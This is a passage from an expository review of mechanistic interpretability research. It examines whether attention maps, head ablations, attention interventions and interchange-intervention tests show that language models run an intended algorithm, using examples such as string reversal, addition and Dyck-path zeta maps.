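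Such a strong signal may correct errors that attention didn't cause. Suppose the correct answer is "c" and the model's heads attend to it in the usual way, but the model is about to write "b" because a feed-forward layer boosts "b". If "b" has a strength of 0.3 and "c" has 0.2, adding 1.0 to "c" makes the model write "c".

The procedure was also tuned on the outcome it was meant to improve. The paper's main text says the intervention used the top 10% of heads, but an appendix says the number of heads and the constant were chosen according to the results. Trying many settings and keeping the best one exaggerates the typical gain unless the final test uses new problems. In their image study, Liu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using a small separate set of examples to select the layers whose attention best matched the marked regions. The simple procedure was also not enough for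 value assignment, where Spiegel and colleagues needed a conditional version.

The paper describes no control that adds the same constant to other tokens. If adding weight to the second letter of a string made the model write the second letter, regardless of which letter was due, the intervention would show that these heads copy whichever token they attend to. If adding weight to random letters also improved accuracy, it would matter less which tokens are marked than the reference map suggests.

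The gain also means different things on different tasks. In reversal, the main difficulty is finding the right letter, and the intervention does that for the model by using the solver's map. The model only has to copy the letter, so one that could copy but not reverse a string might become nearly perfect. On addition problems, the solver can point to the two digits and whatever the map marks for the carry, but the model still has to add them. A large gain there would be better evidence that the rest of the procedure is intact, although it still wouldn't show that the model can find the digits by itself.

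So the experiment shows that supplying information from the marked tokens is often enough to correct the answer. The abstract's claim that attention directly causes the failures is plausible, especially for reversal, where errors also had lower scores. But the evidence doesn't rule out other causes for some failures.

### Why would attention miss the right letter?

Spiegel and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because the models' position encoding doesn't extend well to longer inputs. Llama uses rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so position affects an attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. In reversal, this distance grows with each letter. Training on strings of up to ten letters covers distances up to 19, but the eleventh letter requires 21.

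If unfamiliar distances are the problem, the first ten letters of a long answer should be about as reliable as those of a short one, and errors should become common from the eleventh letter on. But the pre-trained Llama had already seen far longer texts, so these distances are new only for the reversal task.

*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* gives theoretical support for the view that position is a difficulty. It considers a head whose attention scores depend only on position. If the scores depend only on distance and one distance scores highest, the head reads from that distance whenever the sequence is long enough. Such a head can always read from three tokens back, but it can't reverse a string, because reversal requires a different distance for each letter.

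The paper also trained small one-layer, one-head models on sequences of up to 20 tokens and tested them at lengths of 30 to 80. It tried five ways of handling position, including RoPE and a learned vector for each position, and none produced a model that generalised on reversal. The difficulty therefore isn't specific to RoPE. The theory covers only a single layer whose heads don't use token content, so it doesn't show that Llama must fail.

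RoPE can work well on longer inputs when the required distance stays constant. For the task of repeating the token three places back, *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* also compared how a head spreads its attention over distances at length 16, the longest in training, and at length 48. With RoPE, the two patterns coincided and peaked at the right distance, while with learned absolute positions, the head's attention became diffuse at length 48. The hypothesis therefore has to be about tasks like reversal, in which the required distance keeps growing.

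*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) examined models with RoPE that learned to copy strings forwards. Some first-layer heads determined position by attending to the markers around the boundary between input and output. Beyond the training length, this attention pattern became discontinuous and eventually broke down. The models also used surrounding text to find what to copy next, which becomes ambiguous when the string repeats itself. Their last-layer attention was not a clean diagonal even within the training range.

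Matching by content could cause errors in reversal even when the position encoding works correctly. In this alternative method, described earlier for strings without repeated letters, the model finds in the input the letter it has just written and retrieves the one stored there. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, found heads that do this in pre-trained models and called them anti-induction heads. Switching off these heads severely damaged reversal of strings without repeats but left forward copying intact.

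If "d" occurs twice in the input, such a head can't select the right one. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on strings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. It still reversed strings without repeats perfectly, but lost accuracy on strings with repeats. RoPE can't be responsible, because this model uses learned absolute positions. The fine-tuning also shifted the position numbers at random, so it covered every position used in the test.

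AttentionSpan's strings can contain repeated characters. With 50 equally likely characters, about 81% of five-character strings have no repeats, compared with 38% of ten-character strings and about 1% of twenty-character strings. A model that matched single characters would do well on short strings and badly on long ones, much as Llama did. But Llama was right on more than half of the longer strings, nearly all of which would contain repeats, so it can't have relied on single characters alone. It could have matched the last two characters, since pairs repeat far less often, or combined matching with information about position.

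The two explanations predict different mistakes. An unfamiliar distance should cause errors late in the answer, whether or not letters repeat, while content matching should cause errors after repeated letters. Veitsman and colleagues found the second pattern when pre-trained models copied paragraphs of about 500 tokens forwards. Errors almost always began at a token that had more than one possible successor in the text. Checking AttentionSpan's reversal errors for the same pattern would require only the strings and the model's answers.

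The Attn Score would be low in both cases. It would also be low whether a head spreads its attention thinly over the whole string or puts 0.9 of it on a single wrong letter. According to the first version, reasoning errors often involve dispersed attention, but a low score can't distinguish dispersion from attention concentrated on the wrong token, as in the sharpened flip-flop head that Liu and colleagues found reading from the wrong write command. To tell the two apart, researchers need to see where the rest of the attention went.

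### Does the map depend on the algorithm?

The reference maps mark the tokens that a solver uses in its own steps. On most of the tasks, another correct procedure could use other tokens, so a low score isn't evidence that a model runs no correct procedure. This contradicts the first version's claim that the maps are independent of how a model implements the algorithm and that the marked tokens are always crucial.

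| Task | What a correct method needs | How correct methods can differ |
|---|---|---|
| String reversal | The letter at the mirror position | Reading it there or from a neighbour that has stored it |
| Value assignment | The symbol and its value in the table | Reading the table's copy of the symbol directly or only through the value next to it |
| Addition | Both digits in the current column and the carry | Recalculating the carry, inferring it or reading a stored one |
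| Multiplication | Enough information to find each digit | Adding the written partial products or returning to the original numbers |
| Successor | The value of the next number | Using the previous number or counting from the first |
| Flip-flop | The register's current bit | Starting from the latest write or from a later read |

The claim holds best for reversal of random strings, where each output letter depends on only one input letter, so any correct method must get information from that letter. But as the anti-induction heads show, the model can read that information from a neighbouring position. Rollout assigns some weight to this indirect path, though in the earlier invented example it still ranked the needed letter below its neighbour.

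Value assignment is similar. To translate "A" with the table "B1 E0 D1 A1 C0", the model needs the 1 that follows "A". If an earlier layer has stored "A" at the position of that 1, the model can find the 1 without attending to the table's "A" at that step. A reference map that marks both tokens gives this method a lower score than a map that marks only the value.

When a model adds two numbers from right to left, it always needs the digits in the current column, but it can get the carry from several places. To write the 8 in 47 + 38 = 85, it needs the 4, the 3 and the carried 1. It can get the carry by adding 7 and 8 again, or from the position where it wrote the 5, if an earlier layer stored the carry there. If the previous column's digits add up to 9, the carry depends on columns further back, but the model can also infer it from the digit it already wrote for that column, because a 0 means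 there is a carry and a 9 means there isn't. Correct methods can therefore use different tokens, and a single map can't mark exactly the tokens each one uses.

Writing out intermediate results gives a model more ways to reach the same answer. In multiplication, the partial products contain everything needed for the final sum, so a model can ignore the original numbers by then, but it could also calculate from them again. In the successor task, a model that has written "234 235 236" can copy the 2 in 237 from any of those three numbers.

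The flip-flop map depends most clearly on the solver. Suppose a write stores 1 in a register, a flip changes it to 0, a read reports 0, and a second flip follows. The next read must report 1. A solver can start from the write and apply both flips, or start from the earlier read and apply one, and both methods always work. If the map marks the write and both flips, a model that starts from the earlier read gets a low score despite using a correct method. Liu and colleagues' original task already has this ambiguity, because every read repeats the stored bit.

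It is also unclear which tokens count as needed. Changing an "ignore" command to a "write" could change the answer, so the model has to check that command somehow, even though its bit plays no part in the calculation. A solver that looks back for the latest write may leave the "ignore" command unmarked.

Models that solve the same task correctly may attend in very different ways, as Wen and colleagues' bracket models with uniform attention show. One remedy is to derive a map from each of several correct solvers and count a token as necessary only if they all use it, but this covers only methods someone has thought of.

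### Combining the score with the answer

A score is more informative if you also know whether the answer was right. "High" and "low" in the table are best judged against the same model's score on inputs of the same length, with random tokens as a control.

| Attention on marked tokens | Answer | What this supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Right | The model probably read what the solver read | Whether it processed the information by the intended steps or by a shortcut that uses the same tokens |
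| High | Wrong | Finding the tokens was probably not the main problem | Whether later layers, a different procedure or other tokens caused the error |
| Low | Right | The model used a route the score misses, or guessed | Whether that route also works on harder inputs |
| Low | Wrong | The model may have lacked the information | Whether the lack caused the error, followed from an earlier mistake or reflects only the input's length |

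If four errors are enough to judge from, the flip-flop errors in the first version would belong in the second row. The wrong answers in Liu and colleagues' image study and the wrong answers about false claims in Nguyen and Salim's study are better examples. In such cases, adding attention to the marked tokens is unlikely to help much.

Llama's correct reversals belong in the third row if 4.55% counts as low, and its mistakes belong in the fourth. The intervention is most useful in the fourth row because it tests whether the model can answer correctly once it has the information. If it can't, some later step must also be failing.

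Some results don't fit any row. On Sinha and colleagues' visual puzzles, wrong answers came with about equal attention to the chosen option and the correct one, which is neither clearly high nor clearly low. They attribute these errors to misallocated attention. An equal split could also arise if the model couldn't tell which option was right, in which case the attention would reflect the model's uncertainty rather than explain it.

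Spiegel and colleagues accept that stray attention may be harmless. They rule out the correct algorithm only when a model doesn't attend to the relevant tokens at all. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that when attention is very sparse, a weight near zero indicates that one token doesn't depend on another.

None of AttentionSpan's average scores is zero. The lowest is 0.5%, for the flip-flop model trained from scratch and tested on longer inputs. That model was right 50.2% of the time on a question with two possible answers, so its accuracy already showed that it was guessing. The fine-tuned models score between 2.6% and 37.7% on longer inputs. Ruling out the algorithm for them would require evidence that the marked tokens don't influence the answer by any path.

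## What evidence would show that a model runs the intended algorithm?

A reference attention map covers only which tokens a model attends to, while an algorithm also specifies what happens to the information afterwards. Researchers can go further with four kinds of test, listed roughly from weakest to strongest: checking the model's answers on new kinds of input, removing an attention head, changing where heads attend, and replacing an intermediate value inside the model with one from another input. The last comes closest to testing the algorithm's steps, because researchers can use the algorithm to predict how the replacement should change the answer.

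### Candidate algorithms

Each test needs a specific hypothesis, and preferably a rival to compare it with. Eberle and colleagues propose a research programme called AlgEval on this basis. Researchers would build a library of basic operations, such as copying a token or spotting a duplicate, and simple tasks that require them. They would record which mechanisms carry out each operation and how to detect them, then study how models combine the operations. They would also use ablations (removing parts of the model) to test what each part does.

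They illustrate the approach with a search problem, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The prompt described how the rooms of a building connect in a small tree and asked whether a path was valid. The two main candidate algorithms were breadth-first search, which checks every room one step away before going further, and depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next.

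In 14 of the smaller model's 32 layers, the final token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path than to rooms on the incorrect one, and the reverse was true in only three. Eberle and colleagues then looked for the steps of a search. They took the two rooms with the most similar internal vectors in each layer, treated these pairs as a sequence of moves, and compared the sequence with every order in which breadth-first or depth-first search could proceed. On average, only 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search and 24% matched depth-first search. The match was no better in the larger model.

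Eberle and colleagues conclude that the models don't follow either classical search algorithm. This conclusion assumes that each layer carries out about one step and that similar vectors mark the rooms being visited. A model that searched in some other internal format would also fail this comparison. The case study didn't change anything inside the models, so it left out the part of the programme that could have tested these assumptions.

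### Answers on new inputs

Besides longer inputs, researchers can test new symbols, which may reveal that the model has memorised strings. But if "z" never appeared in training, the model never learned to use its vector, so a failure on "z" is weak evidence about the procedure. It is fairer to leave out combinations, for example by training on strings that contain "z" but never start with it, then testing on strings that do.

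More than one procedure could still give the right answers on all of these inputs. Inserting a deliberate mistake into the output can sometimes distinguish them. Suppose a model is reversing "a b c d", and a researcher replaces the first output letter, "d", with "b". The model should still write "c" next if it follows the mirror rule, which goes by position, but "a" if it goes by the last letter written. This test requires no access to the model's internals, but it can only distinguish between methods that someone has thought of.

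### Removing a head

Kadem and Zheng argue that removing attention heads gives stronger evidence than looking at their attention maps, because removal shows whether the model's behaviour depends on those heads. The results can still mislead. Removing one of two heads that do the same job may change little, and setting a head's output to zero can create activations that never occur in normal use. Some researchers reduce the second problem by replacing the output with its average over many inputs.

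A more basic difficulty is making sure that the ablation code removes the intended head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, October 2026) shows that a natural way of writing this code removes a mixture of heads instead. In GPT-2 small, an attention layer joins the 64-number outputs of its 12 heads and multiplies them by the matrix W_O. After the multiplication, each number can depend on every head. The faulty code sets 64 numbers to zero at this point, instead of setting the head's own 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication.

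Suppose two heads output the numbers 2 and 3, and W_O turns these into their sum and difference, (5, −1). Removing the first head means replacing its 2 with 0 before W_O is applied, which gives (3, −3). Setting the first number of the result to zero instead gives (0, −1), where the −1 still contains contributions from both heads.

Huang found the faulty version in existing code and compared it with the correct one on a copying task. Each prompt contained four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. The effects the two versions assigned to the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

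Huang's procedure also includes several controls:

- It measures the log-probability of the right answer. Accuracy was 99.5% on the copying task and 0% on an arithmetic task used for comparison, so it could miss a loss of confidence on the first and couldn't fall any further on the second.
- It selects heads on one half of the examples and measures their effect on the other half.
- It compares the selected heads with 1,000 random sets of the same size, and with another 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers.

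On the held-out examples, removing one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412, equivalent to cutting its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers, and no control set had as large an effect as the selected set. But the selected heads may not be specific to copying. The difference between their effects on copying and arithmetic was only weakly distinguishable from the difference for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Huang therefore claims that the model depends on these heads for the task, but does not claim to know what they compute.

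### Changing where heads attend

Removing a head removes everything it does. To test the attention pattern itself, researchers can change only the head's attention weights, as Spiegel and colleagues did when they added attention to the marked tokens. Two studies from mid-2026 used related interventions and got very different results.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, asked whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help models retain context because other positions attend to them. They added a constant to the scores of all such tokens before the softmax, in every head and layer. At the highest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24% relative to its original level. In OPT-1.3B, the average weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131, so the intervention moved only a small part of the total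 attention.

The behaviour of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model did not reliably improve. A 3-billion-parameter Llama seemed to get worse, although that result rests on only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at long ones, with a net effect of about zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of the information in their vectors rather than the amount of attention they receive.

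The experiment only weakly supports so broad a conclusion. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five places back, so the intervention may have moved less attention than they intended at longer distances. Pushing every head in the same direction could also help some heads and disrupt others. A separate test of retrieval is also inconclusive. They report that the rate at which attention falls with distance didn't predict performance. But of the two models that beat chance, OPT-1.3B was the one whose attention fell more slowly, and it retrieved more at long distances, as one would expect if attention mattered.

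*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) reported a much larger effect in Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. On tasks such as repeating a list of numbers, the probability of the right answer often jumped between one saved copy and the next. When Baherwani and colleagues ran the earlier copy with the later copy's attention maps in up to 16 heads and changed nothing else, they recovered most of the improvement.

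On these prompts, then, the earlier model could already process the information and mainly lacked the right attention. However, the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, and the important heads overlapped only partly between different examples of the copying task.

The researchers also changed attention during training. In one task, a small transformer reads 16 bits and writes 16 new ones. Each new bit records whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd. When each new bit depended on eight input bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers raised the attention scores of those eight bits, training converged in under 1,000 steps.

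This is good evidence that finding the right bits was the main obstacle to learning, because the model quickly learned what to do with them once it was reading them. It is much weaker evidence about how a trained model works. The researchers supplied the attention pattern, so finding it in the trained model wouldn't show how an unaided model solves the task. The task also doesn't require attention, since MLP-Mixer, which combines positions using fixed learned weights, learned it about ten times faster than a transformer.

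### Swapping intermediate values

The strongest of the four tests checks the algorithm's intermediate steps. It applies the theory of causal abstraction, whose central condition is that changing a value in the network has the same effect as changing the matching value in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction*, a 2023 paper, presents the theory as a common language for interpretability research and a safeguard against "just-so" stories about what models do.

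*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that shows how such a test works. The model receives two pairs of items and should answer yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. One candidate algorithm first determines whether the items in the first pair match, then compares the result with the second pair.

Suppose we think a certain group of activations holds the result of the first step. We run the model on "d d e f", record these activations and write them into the model while it processes "a b c c". The table shows what the algorithm predicts.

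| Input | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b c c | No | Yes | No |
| d d e f | Yes | No | No |
| a b c c, with the first step from d d e f | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answer should change to yes, although both original inputs give no. If the activations instead held the model's final answer, the output would stay at no. It would also stay at no if they held only the first letter, because "d b c c" has one unequal pair and one equal pair. With only two possible answers, a single success could be luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

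The same test works for other algorithms with intermediate results. If a model adds 47 and 38 from right to left and stores a carry, replacing the carry with the one from 41 + 32 should change the tens digit of its answer from 8 to 7.

A network often spreads a value over many neurons. Distributed alignment search handles this by learning a rotation of a layer's activations, after which part of the rotated vector should hold the value. Researchers train the rotation to make the swaps work, then test it on new swaps. Sutter and colleagues applied this method to a three-layer network that solved the equality task almost perfectly. The swaps for the two-step algorithm were much less successful in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seems to show where the network holds the result of the first step.

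### Too many matching algorithms

Two papers from 2025 question how much a successful swap proves. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR for two bits. With two hidden layers of three neurons, it was small enough to search exhaustively. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as checking that at least one bit is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking for each bit whether it is 1 while the other is 0.

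Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR, and both passed every swap. They found 159 ways in total of matching the algorithms' steps to the network's neurons. When they started from the network instead, they found 85 parts that could compute XOR on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of perfect matches for complete algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700.

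Méloux and colleagues discuss one reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If two explanations both predict how the network behaves and how to control it, either is good enough for many purposes. This argument is fairly convincing for XOR on two bits, because there are only four inputs and both algorithms are right on all of them. It is less convincing for reversing strings, where two methods can agree on every string in a test but disagree on longer strings or strings with repeated letters.

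Another reply is that such a small task gives researchers few chances to tell algorithms apart, and training the network to compute up to four functions at once did reduce the number of explanations. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why. They also found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. A perfect score for the intended algorithm is therefore stronger evidence if researchers have also tested alternative algorithms and found that they fail.

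Sutter and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a flexible enough mapping can match any algorithm to any network. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task, that each layer preserves all the information about the input, and that setting a layer's activations can produce every output. When they replaced the rotation with a more powerful, non-linear mapping, swaps succeeded more than 80% of the time in an equality network with random weights. On the task of completing sentences about people such as Mary and John, the success rate reached 100% in untrained language models.

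An untrained model has not learned the algorithm, but the swaps still succeed because the mapping can compute the algorithm itself. A network with random weights preserves a lot of information about its input. A powerful mapping can extract this information, calculate the algorithm's answer, and set the activations to values that make the network give that answer.

Geiger and colleagues accept that every network implements every algorithm if any mapping between the two is allowed, but they point out that the mappings required look contrived and must be very complex. This suggests allowing only simple mappings, such as rotations. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the success of linear mappings broadly tracked how well the language model had learned the task, whereas the most complex mapping worked almost perfectly throughout the model's training. The non-linear mappings also failed on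 test sentences with names absent from the mappings' training data.

These results suggest three controls: running the same search on an untrained copy of the network, using the simplest mapping that works, and testing the swaps on new symbols. Restricting the mapping could miss some information, because networks may store it in ways that no rotation can isolate. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear mappings but say they can't justify the preference formally. Even linear mappings sometimes did better on swaps than the model did on the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

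### Models with a known algorithm

Nobody knows in advance which algorithm a trained model runs, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found it. Researchers can test the method on compiled models, whose algorithms are known. Tracr, a compiler that researchers at DeepMind released in 2023, translates programs written in RASP into transformer weights. Researchers could compile one program that reverses strings by position and another that does it by matching letters, then see whether their method can tell the two models apart. If the method finds reversal by position in both, its results on a trained model are weak evidence of which algorithm that model runs.

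Passing this check is only a minimum requirement, because a compiler can give each variable its own place in the residual stream, while training often produces overlapping and approximate representations. Eberle and colleagues also think RASP is currently too limited to describe real language models.

Researchers can also compare models without interpreting either one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) develops an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation, and demonstrates it on toy models and pre-trained language models. If it also works on models compiled from known programs, researchers could use it to estimate which of those programs a trained model most resembles.

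### From attention maps to a theorem

In one case, attention maps led researchers to a new algorithm that they could then prove correct. The algorithm computes the zeta map, a rule that turns each Dyck path into another, with no two paths giving the same result. A Dyck path is a sequence with equal numbers of up-steps (written 1) and down-steps (written 0) that never falls below its starting level. Mathematicians already knew several ways to compute the zeta map, which made it easy to generate training data and check the answers.

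In *From Black Box to Bijection* (2025), Huang, Jackson and Lee trained a small transformer with a one-layer encoder and a one-layer decoder. The encoder reads the whole path, and the decoder writes the result one step at a time, attending to the encoder's vectors through a single head. The model reached 100% accuracy in repeated runs on paths with 13 up-steps, of which there are 742,900.

Three patterns recurred in the decoder's attention maps. When generating the first output step, the decoder attended mostly to positions at the highest level of the path. It did not attend to up-steps at any point. At later steps, its attention often moved from one down-step to the next.

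The researchers inferred a procedure from these patterns and named it the scaffolding map. A peak is an up-step followed immediately by a down-step. The procedure starts at the highest peaks and works down one level at a time. From each peak, one marker moves right along the down-steps and another moves left along the up-steps. At each level, the procedure writes out the steps at the markers and at any new peaks, from right to left.

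In the path 1 1 0 1 0 0, the levels after the six steps are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0, and the peaks are at positions 2 and 4.

| Level | Positions, from right to left | Steps written |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2 | 1 1 |
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 |

The result is 1 1 0 0 1 0.

The researchers then tested their interpretation of the attention maps by blocking the decoder's attention to all up-steps. Accuracy fell by only 1.5%. In a follow-up paper, *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the level of each position from the encoder's vectors, and it was right 84% of the time. They proved that the scaffolding map gives the same result as the zeta map for paths of every length, apart from the direction of reading. The proof compares the two procedures level by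 level and doesn't depend on the neural network.

The theorem proves that the algorithm is correct, but the evidence that the model runs it is weaker. Blocking attention to up-steps shows that the decoder hardly needs to read them directly, which agrees with the attention maps. However, the scaffolding map visits up-steps as well as down-steps, so the decoder must get information about up-steps another way. The encoder may already have copied it to the down-steps, which blocking the decoder's attention can't rule out.

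The probe shows that the encoder's vectors contain information about levels, but not that the decoder uses it. Position alone reveals part of the answer, because the level is even after an even number of steps and odd after an odd number. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the model seems to run only a "fuzzy" version of the algorithm, and that other random starting values can lead to different internal solutions. They also trained each model on paths of a single length, so its accuracy doesn't show that it can handle longer ones.

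To test more directly whether the decoder uses levels, researchers could replace the part of the encoder's vector that seems to hold a down-step's level with the same part from a path where that step is higher. If the decoder uses the level as the scaffolding map does, it should then read that step earlier.
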